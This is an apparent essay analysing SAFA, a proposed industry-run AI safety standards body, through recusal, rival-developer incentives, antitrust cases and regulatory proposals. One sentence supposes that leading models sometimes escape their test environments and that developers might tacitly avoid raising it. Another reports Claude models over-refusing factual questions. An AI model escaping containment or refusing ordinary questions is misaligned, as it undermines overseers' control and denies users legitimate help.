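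In early December 2026, SAFA still seemed to be a plan. Its founders had not settled who could join, whether it would run its own tests or how it would divide that work with the government's testing center. Stan notes that they had published no enforcement powers. Possible leaders under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, but 李 reports that the working group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

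The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and the open-model developers. SAFA's standards could still apply to them once their models reached its thresholds, so they might have to follow rules their competitors wrote.

| Device | What it would take from SAFA's founders | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A say in decisions about their own models and incidents | A say in benchmarks and definitions that apply to everyone |
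| Party status | Votes on findings and on which auditors qualify | Control over much of the evidence |
| Public majority and compulsory fees | Control of the board and the threat to stop paying | Influence through their engineers, who would draft much of the technical detail |

Recusal would help least, because SAFA's main job is to write general standards. Every standard would affect all three founders, and if they all withdrew from those decisions, they would have no reason to be on the board. Recusal would be especially awkward for Christiano if he became SAFA's scientific adviser, an idea the working group has considered. A promise to stay out of OpenAI's affairs and all model evaluations would leave him little to advise on.

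Party status would suit decisions about incidents and auditors, since the founders could explain what happened or what an auditor needs to know while others decide. A board like FINRA's would suit the general standards better, but FINRA's public governors are backed by a federal agency. SAFA's public governors would have to rely on public criticism and their own willingness to resign.

Supporters of an industry-funded body can point out that it would have the money and expertise that the government's testing center lacks. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes funding the body mostly from industry because it has to pay for scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would consult developers on the first tests, update those tests perhaps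 every quarter, and later write secret tests of its own. This sequence is reasonable for a new body that knows little. The danger is that the developers' first list of risks will still shape the tests years later, because each update starts from the previous version.

Competition is another argument for common standards. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman say a more cautious laboratory falls behind its competitors without them. If only one company runs a three-week test, it releases its model three weeks late, but if all of them run it, none falls behind the others. This works only for companies that take part, and SAFA may begin without Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

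Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the founders, has explained why a voluntary body may not be enough. In an essay summarised by Portfolio, he wrote that only a law can make everyone comply, since a single company can undo a voluntary promise by breaking it. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), where he called self-policing by the companies "no substitute for hard law". He added that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other, so a slow standards body could easily fall behind.

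The three companies don't agree on what the government should do either. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, Hassabis prefers the FINRA model, and Altman has called for an international forum that uses access to models and markets as leverage. SAFA may be the only version they can all accept for now because it doesn't commit any of them to a stronger one.

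Some critics doubt the companies' motives. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter, describes the leading labs' safety campaign as an attempt to impose costs that only large companies can afford. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also called the campaign a way to lock out competitors. The charge is hard to prove because a sincere safety rule can have the same effect. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but it wouldn't help an open-model developer that reached the frontier with a small safety team.

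Abdu and Jacobs, two information researchers at the University of Michigan, argue that AI companies call their benchmarks and evaluations "standards" to make corporate expertise look legitimate. The word suggests that many interested parties have agreed on a rule. If three companies write the rule and call it a standard, outsiders may trust it more than the process deserves.

### When rivals share a body

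When an oversight body includes more than one developer, each can gain from the others' problems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results, including findings that the other company might have preferred not to see published. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models helped with harmful requests more readily than its own did, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were uncertain.

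Rivals have less reason to expose a fault that their own models may share. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million if an inquiry delayed a competitor's release, but would lose $30 million if the same inquiry found the fault in its own model. On average, the developer gains from raising the matter only if its own model has less than a one-in-three chance of having the fault. Rivalry is therefore most likely to expose faults that only one company's models have. If all the leading models sometimes escape from their test environments, every developer on the board may prefer to discuss something else, even if none has suggested this to the others.

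Competitors can also use a shared body against a company outside their group. In 1980 an American association that writes fire-safety codes was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The largest maker of steel pipes and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel maker from antitrust law. The association had followed its own rules, which let people with a financial interest join and vote.

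The opposite danger is that developers agree to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had agreed at regular technical meetings not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had told the Commission about the arrangement. The case shows that members of a technical forum can agree not to compete on a subject, and that one member may expose the others when it has something to gain.

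An AI standards body could slip into the same kind of agreement if its minimum tests became the most that any member was expected to do. SAFA could reduce the risk by stating that members may always exceed its standards and by publishing its agendas and minutes. It could also let outsiders, including excluded competitors, add agenda items.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

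The allegation is unproven, and public statements by several executives are weaker evidence of a deal than minutes of a private meeting would be. But the suit may influence SAFA's agenda even if it fails. Hassabis suggested that a standards body might coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. A cautious lawyer could now advise the three founders to keep that subject off the agenda, and it would be hard to tell whether they were avoiding it for legal or commercial reasons. A government agency with the power to approve such talks could remove legal risk as an excuse for avoiding them.

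### What the developer still holds

An oversight body with no developer members, no developer funding and an agenda open to anyone would still have to ask the developer for the model and the records. Brundage (2026), in a paper on auditing frontier AI, writes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The developer could also keep training or using the model while the body deliberated, unless a law or contract required it to wait.

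CNA reports that the six signatories of the White House accord are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, probably before SAFA has any criteria for who qualifies as an auditor. SAFA's founders will then have a reason to write criteria that their existing auditors already meet.

Amodei's essay proposes legal duties that would reduce this power directly. As Portfolio describes the plan, developers would have to assess the risks of models used only internally, and an authority could block a model. Above certain levels of capability, it could also stop training if the developer lacked adequate safety assurances, even without an identified immediate threat. Developers would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop further capabilities, and the authority could extend this period considerably.

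This would make developers wait by default at a stage when they now need nobody's consent. The authority would still have to know that the model existed and what it could do. Amodei therefore also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside large banks.
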